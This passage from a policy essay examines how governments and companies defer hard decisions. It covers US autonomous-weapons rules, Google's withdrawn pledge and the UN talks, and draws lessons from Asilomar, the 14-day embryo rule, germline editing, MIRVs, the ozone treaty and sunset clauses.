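The department has its own rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack, though people often assume it does.

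American officials have defended the flexible wording by arguing that no single level of control suits every weapon. A sailor operating a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles may exercise enough judgment by deciding when to switch it on, because nobody could approve each shot in time. A drone that searches a town for people to attack seems to need much closer control, but a rule that strict might make the gun useless.

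The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This deferral is better designed than Anthropic's in one way, because each weapon stays barred until specific officials have examined evidence about it. But the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, some types are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

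The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define it more precisely in its draft of the annual defense bill. Human operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, step in, and shut it off. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the department would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would also write the existing reviews into law, so a future secretary couldn't simply drop them. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

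Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If both happened, the office would have to judge the weapons' reliability with far fewer resources, which would lower d, the chance of detecting a danger. The same month, President Trump added to the growing pressure to use AI by directing the military and national security agencies to adopt it faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

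Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means as a critical gap in the push to put AI into weapons. If officials disagree about which systems the rule covers, a weapon could miss the review because someone has classified it as something other than autonomous.

### Google's pledge

Google once took a position on military AI that didn't depend on reliability. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyze drone footage. That June, Google published principles that ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The principles still allowed it to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

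Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons set no condition under which it would end, and it applied however accurate the weapons became. Google still dropped it in February 2025, after six years and eight months. The company cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. It didn't claim that AI had become reliable enough for weapons, or that its earlier view had been mistaken. Its new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law. Five months later, it signed its contract with the Pentagon.

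| Wording | What would permit an autonomous weapon | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge, 2018 | Google withdraws the pledge | Google |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon passes the department's reviews | Senior officials |
| "Any lawful use", 2026 | The use is legal | The department, subject to Congress and the courts |
| Anthropic's statement, 2026 | Models are reliable and guardrails exist | Not stated |
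| OpenAI's published terms, 2026 | No law or policy requires human control of the weapon | Whoever interprets the department's policy |

An objection of principle still applies as the technology improves, but a company can still abandon it when circumstances change. An objection based on reliability is easier to defend to people who don't share the company's values, and evidence can settle it. But a company that has relied on it will find it hard to raise a different objection later without seeming to have changed its requirements. Anthropic would have been clearer if it had said whether it would supply a fully autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

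### Thirteen years of talks

Governments have postponed the same question for longer than the companies have. In 2013 the members of a UN treaty on conventional weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held the first meeting in Geneva the next year. By 2019 they had agreed on general principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a stronger rule, and countries can keep developing the weapons while the members disagree.

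On November 21, 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

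States have given several reasons for waiting. The law of war already forbids attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, with any weapon. Autonomous weapons might follow that law better than frightened soldiers do. A ban could also cover useful defensive systems or restrain only the countries that obey it, and states haven't agreed on what it should prohibit.

The last reason looks stronger now than it might have in 2013. Armed forces now also use AI to find and propose targets that a person then approves. A treaty that dealt only with weapons acting entirely alone would not have covered this use. Leicht's objection to early AI laws, that what they try to regulate keeps changing, applies here too.

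The reliability argument doesn't apply equally to every proposal. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and also those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under restrictions, such as limits on where and for how long they operate. A weapon could escape the first ban by becoming more predictable, but not the second, which rests on principle. Neither ban depends on the type of software a weapon uses, so governments could have adopted both without knowing how AI would develop.

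Critics of the delay also argue that existing law depends on having a human who can be held to account. If a weapon kills civilians because of a fault that nobody predicted, a court may struggle to blame the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. More reliable weapons would make such cases rarer, but wouldn't settle who was responsible when they did occur.

The November decision improves on the earlier talks because it sets a date for a text. But governments have postponed the question they disagree about most, which is whether the rules will be binding. Opponents of binding rules can therefore accept detailed wording now and refuse to be bound by it in 2028.

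The United States and China have also made statements about human control, with even less detail. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the leaders agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

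"Involved" could mean that a person approves each attack, or that a person switched the system on that morning. It has been easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use them, and the Senate committee's draft would bar AI from deciding to launch one. Neither the affirmation nor the draft makes an exception for sufficiently reliable AI.

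### What armed forces built in the meantime

Some autonomous weapons are older than the talks. For decades, warships have carried guns that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone can search for enemy radars and attack them without further instructions. Missiles and radars are fairly easy for a machine to recognize. Drones in Ukraine now use partial autonomy on a much less predictable battlefield, and Amodei called such weapons vital to the defense of democracy in his statement.

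The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. Even if they do, their review may mean little if they have no time to check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made this point at a hearing in Washington in September. If a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten officers review them in eight-hour shifts, each target gets less than five minutes. If the system becomes fast enough to propose 5,000, each gets less than one. The officers would still make the final decisions, but they could do little more than trust the system.

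On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. A memo dated November 30, nine days after the decision in Geneva, set the schedule, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The services were to receive directions on robotics career fields by December 4. The Pentagon would discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the month and send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate existing powers instead, according to the memo.

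Most of this concerns buying and organizing large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, many of which a person may still control. It doesn't settle whether any of them may choose human targets on their own. The Pentagon also has serious reasons to hurry, since cheap drones can destroy very expensive equipment and an army without them could lose. But a command with its own career fields, suppliers and four-star leader will have a strong interest in how others answer the targeting question, which is an early sign of what Hughes called momentum.

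The memo gives detailed dates for building the organization, but the standard for human judgment is still undefined. The command aims to begin operating by October 1, 2027, more than a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish their text.

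## What earlier technologies show about waiting

The talks on autonomous weapons haven't finished, so nobody can say how that postponement will end. Scientists and governments also once put off hard decisions about genetic engineering, human embryos, nuclear missiles and the ozone layer, and those postponements are mostly over. In each case we can say what they left open, what happened by default, what brought the question back, who decided it, and how things turned out.

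### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another biologist telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer if they escaped. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he postponed that part of the work.

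Two years later, researchers had an enzyme that made it much easier to splice DNA from different species. Participants at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or other cells.

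The pause would last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter's eleven signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. They wanted an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

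This was a good deferral, as deferrals go, because the experiments stopped by default and the signers set a date to revisit the decision and assigned specific people to prepare for it. Some of the signers were also among the best placed in the world to do the experiments they gave up. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

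When about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975, they had learned little about the hazards. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked what had changed in six months. Scientists had made more progress on stopping the molecules from spreading. The biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on crippling the bacteria, and the bits of DNA that carry genes into them, so that neither could survive outside a laboratory. One group stayed up that night and designed a safer carrier by morning.

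On the last day, an overwhelming majority accepted Brenner's wording that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with safeguards to match. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and couldn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers and weakened organisms that had been thoroughly tested. Some experiments stayed off limits, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. The safeguards would be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. NIH's new committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference.

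NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding, but NIH funded the vast majority of the work. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and most companies chose to follow them.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how NIH eased its original rules, which by 1978 looked needlessly strict. NIH relaxed them in December 1978 and twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used. David Baltimore, who had helped to organize Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for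 institutions with NIH funding.

From 1978, NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, whereas an AI company can publish a new scaling policy on the day it takes effect.

### Did Asilomar succeed?

Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, judged it a success. Scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and most of the work no longer needed regulating. Congress had never passed a restrictive law, which might have been much harder to loosen than guidelines. Berg had been less sure in March 1977, during the public controversy. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, when a television interviewer asked about regrets, Berg said it had been right at the time but wouldn't say whether it would be right to do again.

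*CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, presents Asilomar as a way for scientists to keep control. The organizers invited mostly molecular biologists and limited the agenda to organisms accidentally escaping from laboratories. They left out ethics and biological weapons, and never considered the deliberate release of modified organisms. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Another critical account, *Scientific slop* (2026), adds that most of the restrictions disappeared within a decade "as competitive pressures mounted".

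The charge that the scientists wanted to keep regulators away has some merit. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, recalls that lawyers spent the conference's last evening describing lawsuits and government inspectors, and that this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement by noon the next day.

The claim about competition is weaker. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that one of the technique's inventors, Herbert Boyer, went on to found Genentech in 1976. But NIH also had better evidence by the time it relaxed the rules. At a meeting in 1977, experts had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into something that could cause an epidemic. If competition had been the main force, it's also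 hard to see why the committee kept the guidelines mandatory in 1982.

The omissions did more lasting damage. Berg and Singer say the organizers left out ethics deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative. That was reasonable in 1975, when nobody was close to editing a human gene, but nobody arranged to return to the omitted subjects. Modified crops reached the market with little further debate in the United States, and the argument took place afterward through lawsuits, boycotts and import restrictions. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add a ban on using the technique for biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered it, although the Soviet Union had joined that treaty and was secretly running an enormous weapons program.

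So the scientists handled accidental escapes well and left the other questions to whoever got to them first. Their success was much easier because the hazard of escape turned out to be small. They restricted the work early and regained much of what they had given up once it looked safe, which the earlier worked example suggests is a way to be cautious without losing much. Had the evidence in 1977 been alarming, the same people would have had to give up the most exciting research in their field for years, and nobody knows whether they would have done so.

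Some of the scientists' fears about outside control look exaggerated in hindsight. In the summer of 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents to review the research. The board, which included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, asked for more precautions than NIH did. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such rules later helped the biotechnology industry, because companies could predict what their neighbors would accept. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had such rules, and the area has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The universities would probably have attracted many of those companies anyway, but the rules didn't drive them out.

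### Fourteen days

In 1979 an ethics board advising the US government cautiously supported research on human embryos, as long as nobody kept one alive in the lab for more than 14 days. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Around the fifteenth day, an embryo forms the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will develop. After that it can no longer split into twins, so in one sense it has become an individual.

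According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), Warnock also wanted a limit that inspectors could check, and pointed out that "everyone can count up to 14". The limit barely restricted researchers at first. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* says that keeping embryos alive at all was still a challenge, and two weeks seemed like plenty.

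In 2016 two laboratories grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the 14-day limit. *The beginning of becoming a human* finds that every published experiment of this kind has stayed within the limit, but that at least one article a year since 2016 has proposed moving it. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists in many countries follow, withdrew its support for the limit. Under its new guidance, a review body may approve longer experiments if local law allows them and the public supports them (*Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*).

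Supporters of the change can say that scientists have learned something since 1984. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* reports that British researchers examined rare embryos that had stopped developing at 16 to 19 days and found that nerve cells hadn't begun to form. An embryo of that age presumably can't feel anything. A more definite reason for the change is that researchers know very little about the third and fourth weeks and think studying them could help explain miscarriages and birth defects.

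But the primitive streak still forms when it always did. For someone who thought that an individual begins at that point, the only relevant change is that the limit now constrains research. On this view, loosening the limit is a retreat, and a rather revealing one, because scientists supported the limit as long as none of them could reach it.

Which description fits depends on why a person accepted the 14-day limit. The new evidence supports a later limit if the worry was pain, but is irrelevant if it was individuality. Warnock's committee had to satisfy people with very different views, so it was sensible to choose a number they could all accept for different reasons. But that left them with no shared reason to test against later evidence. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons could create the same problem because it mixes reliability with values.

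The guidance also changed much faster than the law. The scientific society changed its guidance five years after laboratories got close to the 14-day limit. Britain's fertility regulator recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In June 2026 the legal limit was still 14 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, was still reviewing the ethics of a change. The slower process gives the public more of a say, but it delays research that may well turn out to be harmless and useful.

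Meanwhile, the rule no longer clearly covers all of the technology. In 2023 researchers used stem cells, with no egg or sperm, to build structures resembling a 14-day-old embryo. It isn't obvious how to apply a limit counted in days from fertilization to structures that were never fertilized.

### Editing future generations

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which researchers introduced in 2012, made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen spot. A person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to their children. In December 2015, scientists from many countries discussed this at a summit in Washington chaired by David Baltimore. The organizers concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to create children from edited embryos unless and until people knew more about the risks and benefits and there was "broad societal consensus", as *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*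 recounts. They also promised to revisit the question regularly.

The default was therefore restraint, as in 1974. But Berg and colleagues had asked for a specific meeting within months, while the summit's organizers set a condition that nobody knew how to measure. The organizers didn't say whose agreement counted, how much disagreement was acceptable, or who would announce a consensus.

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

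The summit's organizers agreed that the risks were still too great for trials. Yet in the same statement, quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they said it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". The German Ethics Council noticed a broader shift around this time, according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*. Experts had once ruled the practice out until the risks were established, but now they tended to call it "permissible if risks are accurately determined". Taken literally, both positions permit the same experiments, but the second implies that the decision has been made and only some tests remain. It also omits the requirement for public consensus. That requirement had become less prominent over three years of expert discussion, although nobody had shown that the public agreed.

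In March 2019, scientists including Paul Berg and Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, proposed a firmer arrangement, a global moratorium on creating gene-edited children. It would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could permit particular uses, but only after giving public notice and consulting other countries. Governments never formally adopted it. The third summit, in London in 2023, again found the practice unacceptable because nobody had established its safety or put suitable rules in place (*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

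In May 2025 three organizations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. It is easier to tell when ten years have passed than when a consensus has formed, though ten years is as much a guess as the 14-day limit on embryo research was. By the end of that year, a start-up called Preventive had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Its founders said they wouldn't rush, and they may mean it, but they and their investors now have a financial stake in the answer, which almost nobody had before.

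*Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* argues that the arrangement is weak because it relies on scientists' good faith, without a binding international agreement. That seems right, though He Jiankui's experiments are the only publicly known breach, and he went to prison for them. Since late 2015, Congress has barred US regulators from considering applications to edit embryos for a pregnancy, through a clause it has to renew in its spending laws. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from these rules and how much from embryo editing still being unreliable and few parents needing it.

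### Several warheads on one missile

In 1968 the United States first tested a missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. The American and Soviet governments began arms talks the next year, before either had deployed the technology.

Some American officials wanted to use the talks to ban MIRVs. According to the Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race*, the State Department supported a ban, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed it because President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban that included flight tests and required inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that allowed tests, which would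 have let it catch up.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later wrote that the Americans had deliberately set a condition that Moscow couldn't accept. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes his story that Kissinger joked about how clever the Soviets were to suggest banning something only the Americans had. It adds that the American conditions were even tougher than Dobrynin remembered. Dobrynin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and the Soviet proposal wasn't generous either. It is quite possible that no terms for a ban would have been acceptable to both governments.

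The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreement in May 1972. It froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, so both sides went on building multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). The United States already had some in service, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1973, sooner than Nixon and Kissinger had expected.

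Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. An attacker that needed two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo would need 2,000 single-warhead missiles to destroy them all, but only 200 missiles with ten warheads each. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office similarly describes the danger as a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles that could wipe out the best American ones in a surprise attack. Such a force gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis, before they lose their missiles.

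Before a later summit, Kissinger warned Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. In December 1974, he admitted to reporters that he had not thought hard enough in 1969 and 1970 about what a world of MIRVs would be like.

By then a ban had also become harder to verify. Each side could watch the other's missile tests from a distance, so a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to check while the Soviet Union still needed to test. Once both had finished their main tests, satellite images could show how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried. Waiting had reduced r, the chance of still being able to act, even before the politics got more difficult.

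The original reason for MIRVs had also partly disappeared. Officials had wanted them because many warheads could overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, but on the same day as SALT I, the two governments signed a treaty that limited each country to two missile defense sites. The MIRV programs continued anyway, much as BASF had found new uses for its high-pressure plants after the war.

Attempts to reverse the decision mostly failed. In November 1974 the two sides agreed that each could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, including 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. That was more than either had deployed. The two countries added about 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I. In 1993 they signed START II, which would have removed MIRVs from land-based missiles, but it never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, a day after the United States left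 the treaty on missile defenses. The United States did cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014, but it kept MIRVs on its submarines, and Russia kept them on land and at sea.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments spent years arguing over the evidence. In March 1985 they signed a convention in Vienna that required research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

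When governments met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The governments agreed to cut CFCs anyway. Industrialized countries would first freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% of that level, and to 50% by the late 1990s. Developing countries got an extra ten years. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, a 50% cut would only have slowed the buildup.

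Governments left open whether to go further. The treaty required them to reassess the cuts in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. A two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' CFC use could tighten the schedule for everyone, without each country having to ratify the change. The treaty also put the burden on those who wanted to do less, since the final cut to 50% would happen unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of their CFC use, voted to stop it.

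Within months, measurements from aircraft and the ground tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs, and a large scientific review found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. In March 1988 DuPont, the biggest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC use in industrialized countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

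The reviews were only part of the reason for this. Producers were developing substitutes, and the members agreed not to buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Waiting also caused real damage. Companies kept releasing CFCs for more than a decade after Molina and Rowland's warning, and much of that gas is still in the atmosphere. Some of the substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to phase down only in 2016.

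### What the cases have in common with AI

| Case | What people left open | Default meanwhile | What reopened the question | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | How to do risky experiments safely | No such experiments | A meeting the scientists had planned from the start | Scientists, then NIH | Strict rules, which NIH relaxed from 1978 |
| Embryo research | Whether to go beyond 14 days | No longer experiments | Laboratories got close to the limit | A scientific society for guidance, legislatures for the law | Looser guidance, but British law still sets 14 days |
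| Heritable editing | Whether to create edited children | No edited children | Repeated summits, and He Jiankui's announcement | Summit organizers and national governments | One known breach, and continuing restraint |
| MIRVs | Whether to limit warheads per missile | Deployment | The Soviet program | Two rival governments | Thousands more warheads |
| CFCs | How far to cut | Cuts on a fixed schedule | Reviews and new measurements | Members of the treaty | A near-total phaseout |

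MIRVs are the only case in which people could carry on without limits while the question was open, and that case went worst. Restraint was the default in the other cases, but people agree to restraint more easily when they have little to give up, and that may explain both the default and the better results. Nobody was selling genetically engineered products in 1974 or growing embryos for two weeks in 1984, whereas Nixon would have had to give up a weapon that was almost ready.

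Collingridge's dilemma describes MIRVs better than CFCs. By the time the danger of MIRVs was clear to Kissinger, the United States and the Soviet Union both had them. CFCs were in refrigerators all over the world by 1987, but governments still phased them out, because companies could make refrigerators with other chemicals.

AI differs from all five cases, which makes it easier to restrict in some ways and harder in others. Few companies can build a frontier model, probably fewer than the number of laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974. But most of those laboratories depended on one funder, which could cut them off, while AI companies raise private money, compete with one another and work in rival countries. The arms talks involved only two parties and still failed to restrict MIRVs, so having few actors doesn't guarantee restrictions.

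Verification is probably a bigger problem. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. An inspector can also check how long an embryo has been growing. An AI model is more like a MIRVed missile in its silo. Outsiders couldn't see how many warheads the missile carried, and they can see a data center but not what the model inside it can do. AI is arguably even harder to verify, since a government at least knew how many warheads its own missiles carried, while AI companies are often unsure what their own models can do.

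The commercial stakes are also far higher for AI. DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, often at a higher price, so a ban also offered it a new market. An AI company that stops training more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell. The nearest equivalent would be a rule requiring safeguards that some companies already had, which those companies might well support.

AI also leaves much less time to act. NIH issued its full guidelines 23 months after the scientists' letter. If AI's time horizon on software tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated, it would grow more than 80-fold in that time. The ozone layer thinned gradually enough for governments to start with small cuts and deepen them later. That approach would suit an AI harm that builds up slowly, such as growing dependence on flawed systems, but it offers little protection against a single irreversible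 disaster.

These cases can't give a reliable success rate. People remember them because something dramatic happened, or because scientists and diplomats still cite them as models. A committee that forgot to return to a question leaves historians much less evidence, so failures through neglect are probably missing. The cases also aren't independent, since Baltimore helped run both Asilomar and the 2015 summit, and the summit's organizers deliberately looked back to Asilomar. It is also unclear how to score them. Berg and Singer consider Asilomar a success, some of its critics consider it a failure, and the dispute over embryos is still open. Even if the five cases were a random sample and three were clear successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

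## Which arrangements make a promise to revisit hold

Five cases are too few to show which kinds of deferral work. Constitutions and statutes offer many more, because their drafters often postpone decisions. Six devices found there or in AI policy can help ensure that a promise to revisit a decision is kept, though most work poorly alone: a default that bars the activity until someone decides, a fixed date, a trigger that outsiders check, a decision-maker who doesn't gain from delay, safeguards prepared in advance, and an itemized public record of changes.

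### Questions that constitutions leave to later laws

Constitutional drafters who leave a question to later lawmakers reduce what Ginsburg and Dixon call decision costs (the effort of reaching agreement) and error costs (the losses from settling a question early and getting it wrong). Constitutions that defer more often also tend to last longer, even after allowing for differences in wealth and democracy. This correlation may exist only because drafters in stable countries are more willing to trust their successors.

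Sometimes the successors never do the work left to them. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed new political parties, but the law needed to implement this never took effect. Ginsburg and Dixon think this gap contributed to a coup nine years later. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts. Later elections split Congress among so many parties that it left much of this undone, and presidents, courts and state governments settled some of the questions instead.

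Iraq's constitution required a committee to propose amendments within four months, but forming the committee took nearly a year, and its proposals were still stuck in parliament when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote in 2011. The factions that had disagreed over the original text still disagreed, and nothing forced them to reach an agreement.

A review can also come too late. In 1982 Canadians argued fiercely over a clause that lets legislatures override some constitutional rights. By 2006 so many people saw it as part of the system that a party leader's proposal to stop its use won little support.

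For the most serious questions, Ginsburg and Dixon suggest an interim rule that applies until lawmakers pass their own. Australia's constitution did this for federal elections, so voting could go ahead however long parliament took. An interim rule prevents a gap, but it gives no one a reason to hurry. To prompt a decision, the default has to be unwelcome to the people who can decide, as the pause on recombinant DNA research was to the scientists who then organized Asilomar. An AI company whose policy lets training continue until it decides has no such reason to hurry.

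### What happens when laws expire

A law with an expiry date ends if nobody acts, but lawmakers often renew it with little thought. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) describes how sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the act several times after very limited evaluation. In Britain in 2006, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing a law that let the government restrict terrorism suspects without a trial. A committee later spent 32 minutes considering whether to keep its replacement for another five years.

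Expiry dates can even reduce scrutiny at the start. They often help controversial laws pass, because critics expect a proper debate later. Britain's Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in about four days in 2020, with an expiry date two years away and a vote every six months. If members had voted against continuing the temporary powers, ministers would have had 21 days to end them, but the first review got only 90 minutes of debate.

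Renewal isn't always a failure, since a law may still be needed. And Israel's experience suggests that lawmakers don't always renew. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws in a study of Israel's parliament expired. Temporary laws also grew from 3.49% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. The terrorism laws may have differed because security agencies relied on those powers and defended them. But Bar-Siman-Tov's findings also challenge the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation, and a law can expire on schedule without anyone having learned from it.

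American states have tried sunset laws, under which government agencies close unless the legislature renews them. According to a 1990 survey that Molloy and colleagues cite, twelve states gave up these reviews. The reviews cost a lot, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies closed than people had expected. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that early reviews probably brought one-time gains by clearing out low-value agencies, after which the surviving agencies learned how to pass. Cicero Institute's *New Research* is more positive. It describes a study of the states from 1963 to 2022, by the institute's own Ryan Quandt, which found that sunset laws brought economic gains but that the results depended heavily on the laws' design. Both think tanks are sympathetic to these laws, which makes Archbridge's doubts about later reviews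 more convincing.

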